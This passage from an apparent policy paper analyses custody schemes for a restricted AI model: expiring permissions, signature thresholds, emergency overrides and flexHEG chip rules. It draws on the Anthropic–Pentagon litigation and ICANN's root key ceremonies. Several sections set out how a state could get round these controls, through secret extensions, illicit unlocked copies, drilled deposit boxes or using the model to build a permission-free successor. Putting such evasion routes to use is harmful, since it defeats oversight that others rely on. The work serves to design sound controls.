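The government's argument changed after Anthropic sued. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In the next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Department of War's "true concern". On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism and had no basis for suspecting sabotage.

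Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that the judge had given too little weight to "operational uncertainty". A military that plans around a model needs to know beforehand that it can use the model, and it can be less sure of this when the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable worry even if the supplier never refuses a use.

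On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in its review of a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority accepted that the risk existed without requiring any bad motive on Anthropic's part. The majority responded to the company's point about having no kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

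On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

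The majority's point about new versions matters for custody whatever happens to the ruling. An outsider who can't stop use of the current model may still control whether the operator gets new versions. Withholding them would make no difference in the first hour of a missile attack, but it would be serious over a long war. Custodians have this power even under recovery-only custody if new weights can't run until the custodians acknowledge a deposit.

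### How far the dispute carries over to states

The Pentagon would not accept two written restrictions that nobody could enforce technically, so it seems unlikely to accept a lock that it must ask foreign governments to open on a model it uses in combat. The dispute is strong evidence against per-use authorization of military work, at least under the American leadership of 2026.

But the outsider was a company, and a supplier subject to the government's own laws. Anthropic could offer the Pentagon good software, but it could not promise that anyone else would accept limits. A rival state could offer to put the same lock on its own model, and governments usually accept limits on their weapons in return for such offers. Britain and the United States each gave the other a veto over the Thor missiles because both benefited. The Pentagon never had to decide whether it would accept a veto as part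 of a mutual arrangement.

The motives are also hard to separate. The California court found that the sanctions were retaliation for criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that they followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. If the California court is right, the severity of the reaction reflects this particular dispute more than what armed forces can tolerate.

Anthropic could challenge the designation in court, but the courts were cautious. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". A custodian that relies on the operator's own courts to enforce its rights should expect similar caution when it most wants them enforced.

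### Eight days in March 2025

Governments also refuse help for reasons unrelated to how the recipient will use it. On 28 February 2025 Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued on camera at the White House. The United States suspended military aid to Ukraine on 3 March, and CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed on 5 March that the United States had also stopped sharing intelligence for the time being. Ukraine had used that intelligence to find targets and get warning of attacks.

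The pause also affected Maxar, an American satellite firm, which said that the US government had suspended Ukrainian users' access to a government programme that provides its images. On 11 March, after Ukraine said at talks in Jeddah that it was ready to accept a 30-day ceasefire, the United States agreed to lift the pause immediately and resume aid.

The United States wanted Ukraine to negotiate, and Ukraine's need for the intelligence gave Washington leverage. Nobody in Washington had claimed that Ukraine was misusing the intelligence. A state with a blocking vote over another state's AI model would have the same kind of leverage, and could use it in a dispute about trade or a ceasefire. An agreement could list the permitted grounds for refusal, but a custodian could still cite one of them while refusing for a different reason.

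The comparison with Ukraine is imperfect because intelligence has to be collected every day, so Ukraine could not have stored next week's supply. An operator already has the restricted model in its own building and could run it alone if it were not locked. Per-use authorization deliberately makes the operator depend on others, so an ally or rival can cut off its access in a day. A 6-of-9 threshold reduces this risk, because an angry custodian can block use only if three others also refuse.

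### When a refusal is the purpose

For some uses, making the model unavailable would be the purpose of the agreement, although the discussion so far has counted unavailability as a failure. States that restrict a model are probably worried that a government will use it to attack a power grid or design a new weapon, and a government is most tempted to do these things when it is frightened or losing. If custodians could refuse only in peacetime, they would be unable to block these uses when governments were most likely to attempt them.

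Delay can be useful too. In October 1962 President Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards air strikes on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but after several days of discussion he chose a naval blockade. If custodians needed a day to decide, the operator's government would have that day to reconsider. This argument applies to attacks, which can usually wait, but hardly at all to missile defence.

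A simple calculation shows when it is better to keep the model locked. Suppose the custodians can't tell legitimate requests from dangerous ones. Blocking a legitimate request costs L, and allowing a dangerous one costs H. Blocking everything does less harm on average if the share of dangerous requests is greater than

L / (L + H)

If a dangerous use does nine times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one, the lock is worth keeping when more than 10% of crisis requests are dangerous. If the operator could lose a city without the model, blocking a legitimate use may do as much harm as allowing a dangerous one, and the threshold rises to 50%.

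The operator and the custodians will disagree about these numbers, because the operator's people suffer if its missile defence fails, while custodians on another continent suffer mainly if the operator attacks someone. Both sides could judge honestly and still reach opposite answers. A custodian that is also the operator's enemy may not count the loss of a city as a harm at all.

Blocking use of the model is also much easier to justify when custodians decide to do it than when it results from a fault. Custodians who read the requests can block the attack on the power grid and approve the missile defence, whereas a cut cable blocks both. Anyone who defends unavailability in general, on the ground that a locked model can do no harm, has to accept that an enemy could choose when the model is unavailable by cutting a cable. Designers therefore have good reason to make missing and delayed responses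 as rare as they can, even if they want custodians to be able to refuse.

Operators will prepare for a refusal. A government that expects to be refused in wartime might keep an illicit copy of the model, or avoid building its defences around a model that could become unavailable. Avoiding reliance may suit the other parties, because a state that has never planned to fight with the restricted model has less reason to break the agreement when a war starts. An illicit copy leaves the other parties worse off than no agreement, since they would wrongly believe the model was locked.

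## Permissions that expire and other combinations of the two

A government has less reason to hide an unlocked copy of a model if it knows the official copy will keep running for a month after the custodians stop responding. An expiring permission can guarantee this. The custodians sign a statement that lets the operator's sealed hardware run the model until a set date. Until then, the operator works as freely as under recovery-only custody, but the model locks after that date unless the custodians sign a new statement.

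### How long a permission should last

If a permission lasts 90 days and the operator renews it when 30 days remain, renewals happen every 60 days. If a war cuts off the custodians, the model can run for another 30 to 90 days, depending on how recently the operator renewed the permission.

Custodians who want to stop the operator can only decline the next renewal, and the model keeps running until the current permission expires, 30 to 90 days later. The hardware responds the same way whether a custodian refuses or a cable has been cut, so no choice of expiry dates can give the operator a long reserve and the custodians a quick veto.

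The operator can't choose when a war starts, so it should plan on having only 30 days, the low end of the range. The custodians should plan for 90, because an operator that intends to break the agreement can wait until the day after a renewal.

More frequent renewal brings the two ends closer together:

| Permission lasts | Renewed when this much remains | Renewals a year | Operator can count on | Refusal takes at most |
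|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | 6 | 30 days | 90 days |
| 31 days | 30 days | 365 | 30 days | 31 days |
| 14 days | 7 days | 52 | 7 days | 14 days |
| 2 days | 1 day | 365 | 1 day | 2 days |

The 31-day permission gives the operator the same guaranteed reserve as the 90-day one and lets the custodians stop the model in about a third of the time, but it needs a signature every day. Each custodian's server could sign automatically unless its government told it to stop, though officials might then stop paying attention. The 90-day permission needs only six renewals a year, so governments would have time to read the inspectors' reports before each one.

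A reserve also lets the operator ask again. In the earlier crisis example, a 6-of-9 rule worked 74% of the time. Thirty days is probably long enough to fix a connection or wait for a slow decision. If refusal is then the only obstacle, and each custodian has an 80% chance of agreeing, the rule works 91% of the time. Waiting helps much less in the other 9% of cases, where too many custodians refuse.

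A permission can also run out after a fixed amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart mention both kinds of limit for licences that current AI chips might enforce through a software update. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a computing budget, with chips that check in digitally or through a person when they need more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds licences of this type in three. All three would license chips rather than a particular model.

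A budget works poorly in a crisis because use can rise sharply. At 40 jobs a day, a 90-day supply is 3,600 jobs and a 30-day reserve is 1,200, but at 160 jobs a day the reserve would run out in about a week. A budget also lets an operator save jobs for later. After a refusal, 3,600 jobs would last almost ten years at one a day, so a budget needs an expiry date.

### Chip rules that expire every three months

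Aarne and Petrie designed a detailed scheme of this kind, though for rules on chips. Their flexHEG chips would enforce an international set of rules, for instance by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless it passed safety checks. Each version of the rules would come as a software update signed by all the "approvers", a small group of major states or blocs whose public keys are in the chip. Each update would expire after a set period, perhaps three months, timed by a clock in the chip. If the owner hadn't installed a newer update by then, the chip would lock or fall back to stricter rules. The earliest versions might last only a month, so the approvers could fix faults quickly.

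Expiry keeps everyone on the latest rules. Without it, a state could delay installing a strict update until its rivals had installed theirs, and then be the only one still able to break the new rules. A custody agreement could use the same scheme, replacing the chip's update with a permission that names the approved software, the machines and the end date.

When every approver has to sign, any one of them can use an expiry date to blackmail the others. If it refuses to sign the next update, all the chips lock when the current one expires, and the others may concede a great deal to prevent that. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules would gain even more, because its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept running.

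Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring fewer signatures to extend the current rules than to change them. New rules would need every approver, but a majority could extend existing ones. A model with nine custodians might need six signatures to approve new software or add a machine, and five to extend the existing permission. Four dissenters could then block any change, but it would take five to stop the model by refusing an extension. A majority rule gives less protection in a small group, because any two of three blocs can refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

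Blackmail would be easier with a restricted model than with chip rules, because a custodian can lock another state's model with little harm to itself, whereas an approver that lets the chip rules lapse normally stops its own chips too. If several members run the model, they could put all their machines on a single permission, so that anyone who blocked it would also stop their own machines. But then the custodians would have to cut off everyone to cut off one member that had broken the agreement.

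Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome the power to stop everything, because AI development would then need the consent of all the major parties. They think such a veto would be more practical if it covered only chips used for AI research, so that other chips could keep running existing systems.

### Secret extensions

Easy extensions create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose the approvers all sign stricter rules, and one of them then secretly signs an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres. If one signature is enough, the extension is valid, and the chips there cannot detect that newer rules exist. Similarly, for a restricted model, a few friendly custodians could secretly extend a permission that the group had agreed to replace, perhaps because the approved software had turned out to leak weights.

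The simplest of the remedies that Aarne and Petrie discuss is to require more signatures for an extension. A little arithmetic shows how much this helps. If new rules need a signatures, an extension needs b and there are n approvers, then at least

a + b − n

of them must have signed both. With nine approvers who all sign the new rules, one cheat is enough if an extension needs one signature, but it takes five if an extension needs five. If the new rules need only six signatures and an extension five, two cheats can be enough. Raising b makes cheating harder, but it also makes it easier to block an extension, which brings back the blackmail.

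Chips could also attest to the version they are running and block any return to an older one. A government could get around this by reporting some chips as lost, as it could with operating licences. This would work less well for a restricted model that runs only on a short list of sealed machines at inspected sites, because a missing machine would lose its permission at the next renewal.

Each approver could also keep their signing key in a sealed device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting documents. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. With nine custodians and thresholds of six and five, a cheater would have to defeat at least two of these devices.

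### A fallback instead of a shutdown

A chip whose rules have expired doesn't have to lock completely. It could revert to what Aarne and Petrie call a "baseline ruleset", which would always allow sufficiently small computations. They compare this to a bill of rights. If the baseline allowed most work other than AI research, they think the approvers might not need a procedure for extensions, because expiry would do much less damage. But they expect such a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions, and they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

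A model's hardware could similarly fall back to a list of permitted programs, such as a weather forecast or a hospital's scheduling system. In the earlier calculation, a dangerous use did nine times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one, so the lock was worth keeping when more than 10% of requests were dangerous. A fallback that halves the harm of blocking and lets nothing dangerous through lowers that threshold to about 5%. Custodians could then justify a refusal on weaker evidence, but the refusal would also put less pressure on the operator.

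A fallback that limited the number of jobs instead of their type would be easier to build, since the hardware would only have to count jobs. But ten jobs a day could be enough to plan an attack.

### The two groups that guard the internet's root key

The internet has combined routine and emergency custodians since 2010. When someone types a web address, the domain name system finds the computer to contact, and digital signatures make it possible to check the answer. The chain of signatures leads back to a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in sealed devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, its IANA department holds a ceremony where it uses the root key to sign the working keys that will do the daily signing for the next three months.

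Volunteers from the internet's technical community act as custodians. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* divides them into officers, who attend the routine ceremonies, and recovery share holders, who are needed only after a catastrophe. The thresholds come from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025).

| | Officers | Recovery share holders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Seven at each site | Seven for both sites |
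| What each one holds | A metal key to a deposit box at the site, which contains a smart card | A smart card with a share of the key that decrypts the backups |
| Threshold | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Usual work | One or two ceremonies a year | A yearly proof that they still have the card, and an occasional test |

The lower threshold is for work that must happen every quarter. According to *Key Ceremony Roles*, IANA tries to have at least four officers at each ceremony in case one can't take part. Under the 2025 policy, all the cards have the same published PIN, 11223344, so their protection depends on who has access to them.

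In effect, the officers give a permission that expires. Each ceremony produces nine overlapping signatures for the next quarter, each valid for 21 days. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), the ceremony must be held at least 33 days before that quarter begins. If every officer resigned just before a ceremony, the root would still have at least 33 days of signatures left, similar to the operator with a 30-day reserve.

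### The ceremonies of 2020

IANA had to use that reserve in February 2020. The day before a ceremony at El Segundo, staff were replacing a lock when a safe failed to open, although its display showed that they had entered the right combination. According to *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), a locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into it, and its defences against burglars made the job harder. Davies, who runs IANA, worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late, but it signed keys for April to June, so internet users would not have noticed the delay.

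The pandemic threatened the next ceremony, on 23 April, which had to produce signatures for July onwards. A week before it, ICANN's board approved a series of fallbacks, set out in ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020). If the normal ceremony was impossible, IANA would try one with only American officers. If that couldn't happen by 8 May, staff in the Los Angeles area would hold the ceremony without any officers in the room. If that failed by 19 June, the last resort was to stop signing the root and ask network operators worldwide to turn off their checks, which would otherwise start failing in July for lack of signatures.

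IANA went straight to holding the ceremony with local staff. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four ICANN staff members, who stood in for them. Seven people were in the building, and the officers followed by video and could interrupt. IANA signed keys for three quarters instead of one, so it didn't need another ceremony until February 2021. ICANN held back the extra signatures and released them every three months as usual.

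Signing ahead made the system more resilient but reduced the officers' control. They had approved nine months of signatures at once, and under the current policy, the release of advance signatures depends on ICANN and the organisation that does the daily signing, along with executives from both, but not on the officers. A former participant told TechTarget that signing ahead also gives thieves more time to steal the signed material.

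If a model's custodians signed three 90-day permissions at once before an expected crisis, someone other than the operator would have to hold the second and third. Otherwise the custodians would in effect have given the operator a 270-day permission.

### Whether the officers can refuse

The officers sent their keys willingly in 2020, but IANA didn't strictly need them to. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if the officers are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire, staff film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes and sign a record of what they did. According to Davies, staff had already drilled out the boxes of two officers who had resigned. Officers who stayed away in protest could cause delay and embarrassment, but they probably couldn't stop the signing. Their power comes mainly from being witnesses who can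 tell the rest of the internet that something is wrong.

Some network engineers were uneasy when Davies announced the plan on a mailing list in March 2020. Myasoedov replied that using the credentials without the officers present "will shatter confidence" in the system. In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, Kisteleki (2020) joked that the officers' keys were evidently "optional". Kisteleki trusted IANA's staff, but accepted that nobody could prove they had behaved properly after the cameras were switched off.

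The officers' veto is weak because their cards are in ICANN's building, where ICANN can drill to get them. The recovery share holders keep theirs out of ICANN's reach, in places such as their own banks. Custodians who want a real veto over a model should keep their shares in their own countries and read the operator's disaster plan before signing anything, since a plan like IANA's would let them watch the operator but not block it.

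ICANN can accept a weak veto partly because the root key is replaceable. Davies explains that the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, since ICANN can change the key if it detects a break-in. It completed a planned change on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry. Changing the key is slow, because IANA had generated the new one in April 2024, according to its *Root KSK Ceremonies*, and computers around the world then had to be updated to trust it. An emergency change would have to be faster and would presumably cause more disruption. But once computers stop trusting the old key, a thief can't do much with it. Changing a model's data key, by contrast, doesn't protect a decrypted copy that someone has already taken.

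The recovery share holders are also less essential than a model's custodians would be. If they can't attend after the key is lost, IANA generates a temporary key and publishes it. An operator that lost every copy of a model would have to retrain it.

The routine ceremonies are a better precedent. Their output is meant for publication, so ICANN can show the whole process online. A permission to run a model is also just a signature on a short statement, which custodians could read aloud and sign on camera, whereas decrypting the model itself has to happen out of sight.

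### Emergency overrides

Drilling the deposit boxes on camera is an emergency override because it bypasses the usual approval and leaves a record others can see. A model's sealed hardware could offer a similar override by storing a spare permission that the operator can activate alone. The permission might last 14 days and be usable only once until six custodians reset it.

The custodians have no veto while an override lasts. They can only find out about it and respond, for instance with sanctions or by refusing later renewals. Like an audit, the threat of such a response won't restrain an operator that needs the model for a single attack and doesn't mind being found out. The spare permission could therefore be limited to certain software, such as a missile-defence program.

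Publishing the record is difficult because the emergency may have cut the network. If the hardware waits for a public log to confirm the entry, a network failure also blocks the override. If it doesn't wait, the operator can keep the entry secret for a time. One solution would be for the hardware to start at once but reject every later renewal until the custodians had acknowledged the entry. An operator who kept the entry secret would then risk a lock at the end of the 14 days.

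An agreement could also require a few custodians to take part in an override. If each of nine custodians responds only half the time in a crisis, there is a 25% chance of reaching at least six of them and a 98% chance of reaching at least two. An operator with two loyal allies among the custodians would always get its override, so requiring two guards mainly against an impostor or a rogue official.

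An override matters most where custodians approve each job, since it gives an operator that has lost contact 14 days instead of none. An operator with a 90-day permission already has at least 30 days. It would need the override mostly if the outage lasted longer, or if an attack destroyed the approved machines and it had to start the model at a site not named in its permission.

### Approval by category of use

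Custodians can also approve some categories of use for years and review the rest closely. They might permit weather forecasting permanently, renew permission every 90 days for checking power-grid software, and require a separate approval for each job that involves breaking into computers. Anthropic described a similar arrangement in its account of its dispute with the Pentagon, saying that every version of the contract had already allowed missile defence.

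If 30 of the 40 daily jobs were in approved categories, the custodians would have ten requests to read. A 6-of-9 rule would then require at least 60 readings a day instead of 240. The drawback for the operator is that the custodians could learn more about it from each remaining request, because each would be for an unusual job.

Hardware can enforce a category of use only if it can identify which requests belong to it. ICANN's policy allows the root key to sign only the root's own list of keys, apart from proofs that ICANN holds the key. Software can check this because the list has a fixed format. A program that accepts only radar tracks and returns only interception courses could similarly limit a model to missile defence. Limiting a model to checking our own power grid is far harder, because the code for a neighbour's grid looks much the same.

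Permanent approval protects the operator from blackmail, but it also means the custodians couldn't withdraw approval for a category if someone found a dangerous use for it. A very long permission, such as five years, would give the operator most of the same protection.

### Four designs for one model

The following comparison uses invented numbers. One operator runs a restricted model for 40 jobs a day, and six of the nine custodians must agree before they can act. All four designs include the same recovery deposit. The 90-day permissions are renewed when 30 days remain. The override lasts 14 days and can be used once, without the custodians.

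| | Recovery-only | Approval of every job | 90-day permissions | 90-day permissions with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal stops the model | Never | At the next job | After 30 to 90 days | After 44 to 104 days, the last 14 on record |
| Model keeps running through a 20-day loss of contact | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chance that it keeps running through a 60-day loss of contact | 100% | 0% | 50% | 73% |
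| A state that seizes the machines can use them | Indefinitely | For the current job | For up to 90 days | For up to 104 days |
| Requests that custodians read in a year | None | 87,600 | About 36 | About 36 |
| What custodians learn from ordinary use | Nothing | Number, timing and stated purpose of jobs | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, until an override reveals a crisis |
| At the operator's sites | Little, apart from drills | Sealed machines and inspectors | Sealed machines and inspectors | Sealed machines and inspectors |

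The chances for a 60-day loss of contact assume that the loss is equally likely to begin at any point between two renewals. The operator then has 30 to 90 days left, which is enough half the time. The override adds 14 days.

Expiring permissions give the operator most of the privacy and much of the resilience of recovery-only custody. The operator still has to admit inspectors, because a model copied off the machines would keep working after the permission expired. The operator therefore accepts nearly all the intrusion of per-use authorization, and the custodians get only a slow veto in return. They could use it against a state that had left the agreement or had been misusing the model for months, but not to prevent an attack planned for next week.

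Ninety days is also a long time if the main fear is that one partner will seize the data centre. In that time, the partner might use the model to build a successor that needs no permission. Whether it could depends on how much of AI research the model can do, which is changing quickly.

A short permission with a longer override might be a better combination than the fourth design. Suppose permissions last 14 days, the operator renews them when seven remain, and the override lasts 23 days. The operator can still run the model for at least 30 days without its custodians, as it can with plain 90-day permissions. But a refusal stops the model within 37 days instead of 90, and the operator has to start using the override, which leaves a record, by the fifteenth day at the latest. However, the custodians would have to sign about once a week, and an operator that had only lost its connection for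 two weeks would have to declare an emergency.
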